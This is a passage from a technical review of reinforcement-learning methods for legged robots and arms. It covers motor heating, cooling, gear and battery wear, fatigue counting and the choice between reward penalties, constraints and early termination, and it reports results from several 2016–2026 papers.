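In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of reward on the slower motors of a walking Unitree A1. They added a thermal model of the whole robot to the simulator and gave the policy all twelve motor temperatures. Because an episode is too short to heat a motor from cold, they started each episode with the motors at random temperatures, ranging from 35°C or lower to 70°C, with the limit set at 60°C. They also added random loads and forces, since an unloaded robot rarely overheats.

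On hardware, the A1 carried 3 kilograms over flat ground at 1 metre per second. With a policy trained without the thermal reward, a front knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes. With the reward, every motor stayed below 60°C for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. The starting temperatures differed because the tests were outdoors, but the difference in running time is too large for a slightly cooler start to explain.

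In simulations with a heavier, off-centre load, the policy saved torque by making the robot stand taller, pitch its body more and take quicker steps. The feet pushed on the ground about as hard as before, but the new posture let the legs produce more vertical force from the same joint torque.

The policy walked this way even when the motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say limits the robot on steep slopes and stairs. The penalty's design may be partly responsible. To focus it on hot motors, they limited the temperature it uses to between 55 and 65°C. A motor at 20°C is therefore treated as if it were at 55°C, and the reward penalizes rapid heating as if only five degrees of margin remained.

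### Changing the gait only when the motors are hot

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to remove this caution by splitting the job between two policies. They first trained a nominal policy to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles, without any thermal reward. They then froze it and trained a second one, a residual policy, which receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint's target angle:

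target angle = default angle + nominal command + residual correction

The reward for the second stage has three parts. One repeats the rewards for walking, and another penalizes large corrections so that the residual policy changes the gait only when needed. The thermal part multiplies each motor's heating rate by a weight. Wan and colleagues describe this weight as almost zero for cool motors and growing exponentially above about 50°C. Their printed formula keeps the weight constant below 60°C, so anyone who reuses it should check it against that description.

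They compared the result with a single policy that receives temperatures and handles both walking and heat. When they trained this policy on difficult terrain with the thermal reward, it ended up standing still, much as robots do when the energy penalty is too large. It kept moving only when they did its thermal training on nearly flat ground.

In simulation, the robots carried 3 kilograms up slopes and stairs, with 300 trials for each combination of terrain, policy and starting temperature. With motors at 30°C, the two-part policy performed almost as well as the nominal one. At 50°C, it took about 7.1 seconds to cross the stairs instead of 6.7. At 58°C, just below the limit, the motors overheated in about 70% of trials with the nominal policy and fewer than 10% with the two-part policy. But the two-part policy turned away from the climb when the motors heated quickly, so the robot drifted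 off course in about 70% of the stair trials and 45% of the slope trials, and a robot that leaves a staircase sideways may fall. The two-part policy therefore completed at most about 30% of the stair trials from a hot start.

Outdoors, an A1 with a 3-kilogram load attempted a 650-metre route with grass, cobblestones, slopes and stairs. The nominal policy overheated a motor after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. The single thermal policy fell while going down a staircase. The two-part policy finished in about 13 minutes with its motors below 50°C, so they never reached the temperatures at which the simulated robot drifted. The run stopped at the end of the route, so how much longer the robot could have walked is unknown.

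### Penalizing the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues calculate the temperature at which each motor would settle, with heating and cooling in balance, if the robot kept walking the same way. This final temperature depends on the torques and speeds of the gait, not on how warm the motor is now. They don't give the policy any temperatures. An extra 10 watts of winding heat warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds but raises its final temperature by about 20°C. In the example of the two hip torques, comparing final temperatures increases the difference between the gaits from 0.2 to 23°C.

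At each simulation step, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each joint, take a moving average of the squared torque and the absolute speed over about one second, roughly the length of a gait cycle.
2. Set all rates of change in the 13-lump model to zero. This leaves 13 linear equations for the 13 final temperatures, which a computer solves in microseconds.
3. Convert each motor's final temperature to a score x, which is 0 at or below 40°C, rises linearly to 1 at 80°C and continues to rise above that.
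4. Combine the twelve scores into one number and subtract it from the reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.2.

The last step uses a power mean:

penalty = ((x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰)/12)^(1/20)

Suppose one gait heats one motor to 80°C and the other eleven to 50°C, while another gait heats all twelve to 60°C. The first gait has the lower average score, 0.31 against 0.50, but the higher power mean, 0.88 against 0.50. The reward therefore favours the second gait, whose hottest motor is cooler. A plain maximum would make the same choice, but the power mean also responds to the second- and third-hottest motors, which makes training smoother. Penalizing differences between the motors would be a mistake, because a policy could reduce them by heating the cool motors.

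The calculation assumes air at 30°C and bases the cooling on the commanded walking speed. If it used the actual speed, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded. Ségas and colleagues switched on the penalty only after 5,000 training iterations, when the policy could already handle the terrain.

In the hardware comparison from the section on power, a robot carrying a 5-kilogram load walked for 19 minutes with a conventionally trained policy and 174 minutes with the thermal policy. With the thermal policy, the hottest motor stayed 14°C below the shutdown threshold, even though the room was warmer (26°C rather than 22°C). The robot also drew less power, 142 watts instead of 244.

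The robot then walked, without a load, around a 239-metre factory circuit with a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. Under the conventional policy, it overheated after 25 laps and 111 minutes. Under the thermal policy, it completed 47 laps in 193 minutes before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor peaked at 64°C. The paper describes only one endurance run per policy in each setting, but the differences are far too large to be explained by the rooms differing in temperature by a few degrees.

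It is less clear how much of this improvement needs a thermal model. Ségas and colleagues also trained a stronger baseline, which adds the largest squared-torque penalty that still allowed policies to learn all the terrains. They compared the policies' final temperatures in simulation, at 1 metre per second with a 5-kilogram load:

| Training | Hottest predicted motor |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 131°C |
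| Conventional plus squared-torque penalty | 80°C |
| Thermal penalty, weight 0.2 | 72°C |
| Thermal penalty, weight 0.3 | 67°C |

The simple penalty achieved most of the reduction, and a thermal penalty with a weight of 0.1 didn't beat it, so penalizing squared torque is a reasonable first step for an engineer without a thermal model. But its 80°C leaves little margin below the 86°C threshold. On the real robot with a load, the thermal policy's measured gait led to a final temperature 4.6°C higher than the simulated one. The same difference would put the simple-penalty policy within about 1.5°C of a shutdown in a 30°C room. Nobody has run the simple-penalty policy on hardware, so the conventional policy's 19 minutes are a weak baseline.

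Ségas and colleagues also removed three terms from the thermal policy's reward, two on mechanical power and one on body height, because they considered them redundant. The robot walked upright under the thermal policy but in a crouch under the conventional one. If the height term kept the conventional robot low, removing it may account for part of the gain.

The cooler gait followed the commanded speed less accurately on stairs. At 0.8 metres per second in simulation, its velocity error was 18 to 19% larger than the conventional policy's, or about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second. The squared-torque penalty caused a similar loss of accuracy, though with more variation between training runs on open stairs. The loss therefore probably comes from using less torque in general. On uphill slopes, the thermal policy's error was 20% smaller than the conventional policy's. Raising the weight to 0.3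 increased the velocity error on several terrains and lowered temperatures by only 2 to 4°C, so the policy used on the robot had a weight of 0.2. All the policies stayed upright in at least 99.7% of trials.

Because the policy has no temperature input, it walks the same way with cold motors as with hot ones. A robot that only has to climb one flight of stairs therefore loses a little accuracy in exchange for endurance it won't use. The policy also can't walk more conservatively when the day is hotter or the load heavier than in training. Ségas and colleagues propose adding a separate controller that adjusts the commanded speed using the thermal model's predictions. Wan and colleagues' policy can adapt to temperature, but its behaviour near the limit is much less reliable. For long, steady work, the evidence favours Ségas and colleagues' approach.

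### Cooling the motor instead

A designer can also improve the cooling, which lowers R_T and therefore the final temperature at the same torque. On April 19, 2026, Lightning, a humanoid built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* reports that Lightning's liquid cooling system circulates more than four litres a minute.

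IEEE Spectrum's *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains why Honor's Lightning robot needed liquid cooling. Honor hasn't published its motor data, so the article uses a commercial motor of similar size to estimate the heat at Lightning's average speed of 7 metres per second. Each knee motor would produce about 150 watts, more than ordinary air cooling can remove continuously. To stay within 60°C of the air temperature, the motor would have to lose 2.5 watts per degree of difference, about nine times what a Go2's front thigh motor loses to the air at walking speed. A larger motor on a faster robot cools better, but probably not nine times better. Four litres of water a minute could carry away 150 watts while warming by half a degree. Each of the four main leg motors has its own cooling circuit.

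Cooling alone doesn't explain the victory. Several competitors, including the humanoid Tiangong, also had liquid-cooled joints, according to AMDT Lab's *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications*. Gearing also affects the heat. IEEE Spectrum estimates that a 45:1 gearbox is best for running at this speed and a 30:1 gearbox for walking. Running with the 30:1 gearbox would more than double the heat in the knee, to over 300 watts.

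Liquid cooling adds weight, cost and a pump that draws power. It also adds another cumulative state, the coolant temperature, which rises during a run if the radiator can't release heat as fast as the motors produce it. A simulator that models the coolant as always cold would again overstate how long the robot can run.

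## Modelling wear, fatigue and battery ageing

Wear, fatigue and battery ageing accumulate until someone replaces the part, unlike motor heat, which dissipates when the robot rests. Wear removes material from surfaces that rub. Fatigue grows cracks in parts such as gear teeth under repeated loads, any one of which the part could easily survive.

This damage also changes how the robot moves. Worn gears have more backlash, and an old battery has less capacity and more internal resistance. If the resistance of the earlier example pack doubled with age, a 60-ampere current would lower its voltage by 16 volts instead of 8. This would reduce the example joint's top speed from 44.4 to 35.6 rad/s. A simulator that starts every episode with new hardware omits both the damage and these effects.

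### Stress-life curves and Miner's sum

To measure fatigue, engineers load a sample back and forth at a fixed stress until it breaks, then repeat the test at other stresses. The results form a stress-life curve, which often follows Basquin's law:

N = a S^(−b)

N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the size of the stress cycle, and a and b are constants of the material. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) gives b = 3 as the standard value for crack growth and b = 5 as a common choice when most of the life passes before a crack forms. With b = 5, doubling S divides the number of cycles to failure by 32.

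Miner's rule extends the curve to mixed loads by adding up the share of life that each kind of cycle uses:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of the first size and N₁ is the number the part would survive at that size alone. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. Suppose a gear tooth survives a million cycles of 10 newton-metres. With b = 5 it survives 31,250 cycles of 20 newton-metres, so half a million of the small cycles and 15,625 of the large ones bring D to 1. The rule does not account for the order of the cycles, although in real metal an early overload can change how fast later cracks grow.

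A policy that reverses the torque at every step, 50 times a second, produces 25 load cycles a second, or a million in about 11 hours. Whether the gear survives them depends on their size. If tooth stress is proportional to torque and b is 5, jitter between 5 and −5 newton-metres does as much damage as one cycle between 36 and −36 newton-metres every 13 minutes. If b is 3, it does as much damage as one such cycle every 15 seconds. A bang-bang policy that switches between 36 and −36 at every step produces 25 of these larger cycles a second.

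### The cubic law for bearings and strain-wave gears

The international standard ISO 281 gives the life of a ball bearing as

L = (C/P)³ million revolutions

where P is the load and C is a rating from the maker's catalogue. Nine out of ten bearings should last at least that long. Doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth. For roller bearings the exponent is 10/3, and doubling the load cuts the life to about a tenth.

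Harmonic Drive, a maker of strain-wave gears, uses the cubic law in its catalogues for the bearing inside the gear's flexible toothed ring:

life = rated life × (rated torque / average torque)³ × (rated speed / average speed)

A gear rated for 7,000 hours at 20 newton-metres therefore lasts 875 hours at 40, if the speed is the same. The average torque in this formula is a cubic mean, which the designer finds by cubing the torque, averaging the result with more weight on faster motion, and taking the cube root. The section on heat describes a motor that delivers 20 newton-metres for a quarter of the time and heats up as much as one holding a steady 10. At constant speed, the first motor's cubic mean torque is 12.6 newton-metres, so its gear's bearing wears out twice as fast as the second's.

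This kind of bearing damage is easy to compute in a simulator. The share of life used in each step is proportional to |ω||τ|³, where ω is the speed and τ the torque, so the designer can subtract it from the reward. But the formula predicts almost no damage from jitter, because a bearing that rocks through a fraction of a degree hardly completes any revolutions. Such rocking can damage real bearings by pushing the lubricant out of the contact. Jitter also fatigues gear teeth, and computing that damage requires counting load cycles.

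### Counting cycles in an irregular load

A walking robot's torque rises and falls irregularly, so it isn't obvious where one cycle ends and the next begins. Rainflow counting identifies cycles from the turning points, where the torque stops rising or falling. As *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017) explains, the algorithm examines four successive turning points at a time. If the swing between the middle two is no larger than the swings on either side, it counts the middle swing as a full cycle and deletes those two points. It repeats this until no such swing is left, then counts each remaining swing as half a cycle.

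Suppose a joint's torque goes from 0 to 20 newton-metres, dips to 12, rises to 30 and returns to 0. Rainflow counts the dip as one cycle of 8 newton-metres and removes it, leaving a rise from 0 to 30 and a fall back to 0, which it counts as one cycle of 30. Treating each of the four swings as half a cycle would miss that the dip only interrupts a larger rise from 0 to 30, and with b = 5 it would underestimate the damage by 40%.

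The damage a command does can therefore depend on torques applied to the joint long before. Suppose two identical joints are both at 20 newton-metres and about to rise to 30. The first began at 0, rose to 20, dipped to 12 and came back to 20. The second began at 12 and rose to 20. The rise to 30 extends a swing that started at 0 in the first joint and at 12 in the second. With b = 5, the same command does 11 times as much damage to the first joint.

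Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and command determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The two joints can have the same angle, speed and torque, so a state made up of those quantities lacks this property if the reward includes fatigue. To restore it, the designer can add the turning points that rainflow hasn't yet paired to the state. The list of these points has no fixed length, because a load can make ever smaller swings inside larger ones.

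### Turning damage into a training signal

One solution is to charge each step for its marginal damage, the amount by which it increases the total so far. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, did this for a simulated 200-kilowatt-hour battery that trades electricity and helps to stabilise the grid. They price a charge or discharge swing of depth d at αe^(βd), where α and β depend on the battery. They add the charge at the last three turning points to the state, and each step costs

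αe^(β|c + b − c₂|) − αe^(β|c − c₂|)

where c is the present charge, b is the change in this step and c₂ is the charge at the latest turning point.

They compared this with a policy trained on a fixed ageing cost per unit of energy. The new policy earned a higher total reward on 44 of the 60 test days, and on 49 of the 60 when the cost of ageing was doubled. Most of the gain came from less ageing. The score used the same ageing law as the training, and no real battery was involved.

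The step costs that Kwon and Zhu describe as exactly equivalent to rainflow counting differ from it in two ways. First, if the charge goes from 0 to 30%, down to 10% and up to 20%, the method drops the 0 from its memory. If the charge then falls to 5% and rises to 40%, rainflow measures the last rise from 0, while the method measures it from 5%. Second, the step costs of a swing of depth d add up to α(e^(βd) − 1), which omits a fixed cost of α per swing. With their β of 1.3, one full-depth swing costs slightly less than two half-depth ones under the original law (3.67α against 3.83α) but more under the step costs (2.67α against 1.83α), so the step costs reward the opposite behaviour.

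Later work handles the dependence on history in different ways. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) trains with a simpler reward that discourages deep swings and needs only the latest turning point. It uses full rainflow counting only to evaluate the result, because as a reward it would come too rarely and too late. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) trains on the exact rainflow damage of a whole simulated day. Rainflow counting has no useful gradient between turning points, so the paper uses an approximate one there. In a test on 3,650 battery-days, its network came within 3.33% of a conventional solver's result and took 62 seconds, compared with the solver's 9.7 hours.

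Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues also multiply the damage by the cost of replacing the battery, so ageing and electricity are both in dollars and can be added without weights. In their model, a cycle of depth δ uses 0.000524 × δ^2.03 of the battery's life. For a 1,000-dollar battery, a full-depth cycle costs about 52 cents and a half-depth cycle 13 cents, before a correction for discharge losses. If the same law held for a robot's battery, recharging halfway through a long run would halve the ageing. But both laws leave out heat and high currents, which probably matter more for a jumping robot's battery than for one that takes hours to empty.

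The same method works for a gearbox. If it costs 1,000 dollars and lasts a million cycles, each cycle costs a tenth of a cent, and a policy that puts it through 25 cycles a second causes 90 dollars of wear an hour. A walking robot's reward isn't usually in dollars, though, so the designer has to decide how much a metre of walking is worth in dollars.

A policy can also observe the damage itself. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) has a battery-trading example whose state includes the battery's present capacity as well as its charge, so a policy can treat an old battery differently from a new one. Even constant torque reversals use only 500 of a million cycles in a 20-second episode, so training episodes have to start at different levels of damage, as they do for battery voltage. Observing damage gives the policy no reason to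 avoid causing more, so the reward also has to penalise damage.

*RUL-Aware RRT* (Li, Zeng and Li, 2026) combines the two in a motion planner for a six-joint arm. The planner penalises moving a joint more when it has little life left. In simulations that started with healthy joints, the weakest joint had 0.5 to 4.1% more life left after 80 tasks than with an ordinary planner. The small effect isn't surprising, because with the published settings the health term raises the penalty for moving a healthy joint by only 0.1%, and by about 5% for a joint with a tenth of its life left when the others are new. The simulation measures wear by total joint travel and ignores torque. The new planner also switches to total joint travel as its measure of distance, so some of the gain may come from that change.

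### Tools that a robot used until they broke

The best hardware evidence that a fatigue model can improve a policy comes from tools held by a robot. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained a robot arm to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet and to open a door by its handle, using plastic tools with strong and weak regions. After each simulated episode, they computed the stress throughout the tool, counted cycles with rainflow and applied Miner's rule. The tool's remaining life is

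life = 1/D − 1

where D is the damage one episode does to the most damaged part of the tool. A value of 1,000 means that the tool should survive a thousand more repetitions.

They reward a long tool life only if the task succeeded, since a robot could otherwise preserve the tool by not using it. Tool life is known only at the end of the episode, so they also credit earlier steps, and in the pushing task this credit shrinks by 5% for each step further back. They don't know in advance what counts as a long life for a given tool, so they scale the reward to the range seen in the last 500 successful episodes. In the simulated pushing task, this made tools last 1.33 to 8.01 times as long. Minimizing the torque at the arm's end worked less well, because a gentle push in the wrong place can still concentrate stress in a weak part of the tool.

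Wu and colleagues then printed two of the tools, cut small notches into them to speed up failure, and had the real arm repeat each task until the tool broke. The table gives the average number of repetitions across three trials. "Over" means the team stopped the test with the tool still intact.

| Task | Trained for the task only | Trained with the life reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
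| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The life reward helped in all four cases, and the tools mostly broke where the simulation had predicted the shortest life. The size of the gain was harder to predict. For the second tool in the door task, the simulation predicted 6.49 times the life, but the real improvement was 1.6 times. Fatigue laws magnify errors in stress. With b = 5, a stress estimate that is 10% too low makes the predicted life 69% too long. Fatigue models are therefore more useful for ranking policies than for predicting when a part will fail. Wu and colleagues' policy also doesn't observe how worn the tool is, and the tool wore out rather than the robot's own joints.

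### Training with joints that are already weak

In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) train a policy to control a robot after its joints have been damaged. They give each simulated joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's commands to that joint by this value. A second network estimates the health values from the last ten observations and commands, and the policy takes these estimates as inputs.

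They compared this with a policy trained on healthy joints and one trained on degraded joints without health estimates. On flat ground with one to eight degraded joints, a simulated Unitree Go2 scored 12.4 with the healthy-joint policy, 18.2 with the policy that lacked health estimates and 36.1 with the policy that had them. When a simulated robot arm stacked cubes, the success rates were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%, in the same order. Training on degraded joints thus helped much less when the policy couldn't tell which joints were degraded. The results are averages over three training runs.

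Multiplying commands by a health value is a crude model of wear. On the Go2, the commands are offsets from a default joint angle, so the controller still holds a joint with zero health at that angle instead of letting it go limp. A worn gear also differs from a weak motor because it can still transmit a large torque once its teeth cross the wider gap between them. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) models worn gears more directly by adding backlash and friction in its tests of robot-arm policies.

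Zhang and colleagues train with random damage that doesn't depend on what the policy does, so the policy can learn to walk well with a damaged joint but isn't rewarded for protecting a healthy one. The same is true of *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm on random faults and includes no model of actuator damage in the reward.

### Fatigue that recovers

The word "fatigue" has another meaning in some work on legged robots. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, give a Unitree Go2 policy a fatigue value for each joint, modelled on tired muscles:

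new fatigue = (old fatigue + |τ| × time step) × β

The recovery factor β is below 1, so the fatigue value falls back toward zero when the joint rests, whereas material damage is permanent. The value also grows in proportion to torque, but under the cubic law twice the torque does eight times the damage. The value behaves more like a rough measure of motor temperature, and after a night's rest it would be zero even for a joint whose gears are nearly worn out.

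SATA's reward penalizes torque in fatigued joints, which may help spread the load between the legs. The robot walked a 1.2-kilometre indoor and outdoor route, but the researchers didn't measure wear. When they removed the muscle model in simulation, the robot failed to learn a proper gait. The muscle model includes the parts that smooth and limit torque as well as the fatigue value, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. *GPO* (2026) reuses the same fatigue value for four- and six-legged robots.

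### Tests to failure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have predicted the life of a robot's joints with a wear model and then run the robot until they failed. The closest is *BiPathCPG* (2026), in which Kapa, Singh and colleagues bench-tested 3D-printed robot gearboxes. At peak loads of about 8 newton-metres, a gearbox ran for 12 hours with negligible wear. At about 28 newton-metres, gears stripped after 45 minutes in one test and 37 in another. Their new gearbox design had withstood 36.5 newton-metres at standstill, so a simulator that only capped torque at that limit would have allowed the load that stripped the gears within an hour.

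The test didn't include a wear model, and it can't confirm the cubic law. That law predicts that 3.5 times the load cuts life to about one forty-third, which would mean a life of about 29 hours at the lower load, but the test at that load stopped at 12 hours. Any exponent above about 2.3 fits the results, and plastic gears may follow a different law from steel bearings.

Other endurance tests ended before anything broke or used different kinds of machines. *ORCA* (2025) reports that its robot hand made more than 2,200 grasps in 2.5 hours without a breakdown, and leaves tests to failure for later. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) uses measurements of growing play in a gear stage over 400 hours. However, the gears came from an angle grinder and repeated the same 100-second load cycle, which is far more regular than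 the load a learned gait puts on a gearbox.

Testing a wear model on a robot would require several gearboxes of the same type for each policy, because nominally identical parts fail at very different times. It would also require long runs at realistic loads, because raising the load to save time makes the result depend on the load exponent that the test is supposed to check. Until someone does this, an engineer can measure backlash and friction at regular intervals on robots already in use, and check whether the joints with the highest predicted damage loosen first.

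## Choosing between reward penalties and hard constraints

A simulator may compute torque limits, power, heat and wear correctly, but its designer must still decide what happens when the policy exceeds a limit. The simulator can withhold the torque, cut off future reward, or allow the motion and subtract a penalty from the reward. These choices lead to different policies even with the same motor curve.

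The table lists six options, roughly from weakest to strongest. Here r is the reward at one step, J the total reward, π(s) the policy's command in state s, τ the requested torque, ω the joint's speed, and e the amount by which τ exceeds its limit, in newton-metres.

| Option | Formula | What the policy experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | r − λe² | Excess torque works, but costs reward |
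| Smoothness regularizer | J − λ × (average change in π(s) from step to step) | Abrupt changes cost something; steady excess torque is free |
| Constrained objective | Maximize J while the average cost C stays below a budget d | The price of excess torque changes until the average fits the budget |
| Termination | Multiply this and all later rewards by 1 − δ | Excess torque puts the rest of the episode's reward at risk |
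| Limited action space | Commands only between a_min and a_max | Larger commands don't exist |
| Clipped torque | τ cut to the range from τ_min(ω) to τ_max(ω) | Larger commands exist, but have no further effect |

### What a penalty does to a limit

Suppose each newton-metre of excess torque makes a robot run a little faster and so earns 0.05 reward. With a quadratic penalty, the net gain is

0.05e − λe²

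which is largest at e = 0.05/(2λ). At λ = 0.001, the best excess is 25 newton-metres. Raising λ to 0.01 lowers it to 2.5, and raising λ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.25, but no finite weight brings it to zero, because the first sliver of excess costs almost nothing. A quadratic penalty therefore puts a price on the limit and does not enforce it.

If the penalty is instead proportional to e, the best excess is exactly zero when the coefficient is above 0.05 per newton-metre, but below that the penalty doesn't limit the excess. The value of extra torque also varies from moment to moment. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, discounted future reward totals about 100, so a burst of excess torque that prevents a fall can be worth far more than 0.05 per newton-metre.

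An enormous penalty weight causes other problems. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes tasks on a two-link pendulum and a robot arm in which a heavily weighted penalty on squared speed made performance collapse. A few very fast samples produced huge negative rewards, which spoiled the predictions of the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. Capping the squared speed at 4 in the penalty prevented the collapse, but any speed beyond the cap adds no further penalty.

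Large penalties can also make falling score better than staying upright. If the average step scores −0.5, an episode of 1,000 steps totals −500, while one that ends when the robot falls after 50 steps totals only −25. *Transformer Transformer* (2026), a paper on designing robots and their controllers together, avoids this by setting negative rewards to zero. Its reward subtracts 0.00005 times the squared torque from a tracking score of at most 1. Once the squared torque passes 20,000, the reward is always zero, so the policy gets no signal to reduce the torque slightly.

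Finding usable weights can take a long time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work on human-like gaits needed an extensive search to set four of them. In contrast, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, used the same reward weights for all their robot-arm tasks and found that performance hardly depended on the exact values. However, good performance across different weights is little evidence that the resulting policy respects a motor limit.

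### Smooth commands can still ask for too much

A smoothness regularizer adds a term to the training objective that discourages abrupt commands. CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), a method by Mysore and colleagues, whose drone study appeared in the section on recognizing exploitation, uses two such terms:

λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_t+1)‖ + λ_S ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖

The λ_T term penalizes differences between the commands at successive steps. The λ_S term penalizes differences between the commands for a state s and a slightly altered copy s̃, so that sensor noise doesn't make the command jump. Lipschitz-constrained policies are also trained to produce smooth commands, using a penalty on the policy's gradient with respect to its observations. A policy with Lipschitz constant L never changes its command by more than L times the change in its observations, but a penalty encourages a small L without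 guaranteeing one.

Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, tested another method on a 1:43-scale race car. Their policy commands how fast the throttle and steering change, so holding a steady turn costs nothing. Policy output regularization then subtracts a quadratic cost when the policy is updated:

Q(s, π(s)) − π(s)ᵀ M π(s)

Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, and the matrix M weights throttle and steering separately. Because the penalty is applied in the update rather than in the reward, the algorithm doesn't have to distinguish low rewards caused by a bad position on the track from those caused by a jerky command.

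All the policies trained in simulation with randomized dynamics. On the real car, the results were:

| Controller | Lap time | Time outside the track limits, per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no regularizer | 13.53 s | 2.15 s |
| Learned, penalty on the network's weights | 13.18 s | 1.79 s |
| Learned, policy output regularization | 11.43 s | 1.07 s |
| Model predictive controller | 10.57 s | 1.53 s |

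A version with the quadratic cost in the reward learned slowly and drove so badly that Chisari and colleagues left it out of the real-car results. In simulation, the output regularizer cut a measure of throttle jerkiness by two thirds, but it cut the same measure for steering by less than a third, leaving it at twice the predictive controller's level.

These smoothness regularizers reduce jitter, but none of them includes the motor's limits, so a designer has to handle torque separately. A policy that always commands 40 newton-metres has a Lipschitz constant of zero and incurs no CAPS penalty, yet mjlab's example knee can deliver only 10 newton-metres at 24 rad/s. Smoother commands don't necessarily make a policy robust either. When Seyde and colleagues penalized the size and change of commands on a simulated walker and quadruped, the gaits were only slightly more robust to sensor faults.

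### Budgets instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state a limit in physical units. The classical method gives each constraint a multiplier μ, which plays the part of the penalty weight, and adjusts it during training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − d))

C is the current policy's average cost, d is the budget and η is a small step size. The penalty weight rises while C is above d and falls while C is below it.

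If the cost in the example above is e² and the budget is 1, the multiplier settles at 0.025, because the best excess at that value is 0.05/(2 × 0.025) = 1 newton-metre. If a better gait later makes each excess newton-metre worth 0.10, the multiplier rises to 0.05 and the excess stays at 1. With a fixed penalty of 0.025, the excess would grow to 2. However, the budget limits only the average cost, which is also 1 for a policy that exceeds the torque limit by 10 newton-metres in 1% of steps and stays within it otherwise.

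Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, brought this approach to a wide range of walking robots. They considered multipliers too sensitive to their starting values and often unstable, so they used a logarithmic barrier:

maximize J + Σ log(d_k − C_k)/t

For each constraint k, the penalty increases at a rate of 1/(t(d_k − C_k)) per unit of cost. With their setting of t = 100, this rate is 0.01 when the policy's cost is 1 unit below its budget and 1 when it is 0.01 below. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over budget, as an untrained one usually is, so their algorithm moves each budget to just above the current cost and brings it back as the policy improves.

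Policies for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms each used three reward terms and 11 constraints. Among the reward weights, only the one on torque changed from robot to robot, and doubling it on one robot violated none of the constraints. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from the real quadruped Raibo, the torque cost was 0.002, below the limit of 0.025.

That budget still allows frequent violations. On a twelve-joint robot, each joint outside its torque range adds one twelfth to the cost, so a budget of 0.025 would let a single knee exceed its limit in 30% of steps. The measured 0.002 corresponds to one joint exceeding its limit in 2.4% of steps, by an unknown amount. The torque and speed ranges came from robot description files, so a policy could satisfy both constraints and still require a combination of torque and speed that the real motors can't produce.

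Kim and colleagues also compared how much tuning the two approaches needed. They started with a simulated robot that dragged its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. Fixing all three problems took nine rounds of changing reward weights. In one round, raising the slip penalty a hundredfold cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one for each problem. Kim and colleagues were testing their own method, and the comparison involved no motor limits, but it illustrates why a budget in metres per second is easier to choose than a weight of 1,000.

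### Losing the future reward

A designer can instead end the episode when the policy breaks a limit. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried this on Solo-12, a light quadruped whose joint torques should stay below 3 newton-metres. They set more than 60 constraints, and an untrained robot probably always violates at least one, so the policy earned no reward and learned nothing.

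Their method makes termination gradual. At each step, it computes

δ = max over all constraints of p × min(excess / largest recent excess, 1)

and multiplies this reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The physical simulation carries on, so the policy can still learn how to get back within the limit. For soft constraints, such as torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For hard constraints, such as hitting the ground with the body, it is 1, and any violation removes all further reward.

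Suppose p is 0.25, the largest recent excess is 2 newton-metres, and a joint exceeds its limit by 1 newton-metre. Then δ is 0.125, and the policy keeps 87.5% of its future reward. If the excess lasts eight steps, it keeps 34%. If the future reward is 100, the first step alone reduces it by 12.5, far more than the 0.05 that the extra torque gained in the earlier example. As violations shrink, so does the largest recent excess, and each remaining newton-metre is penalised more. But the same violation takes away less when the policy has little future reward.

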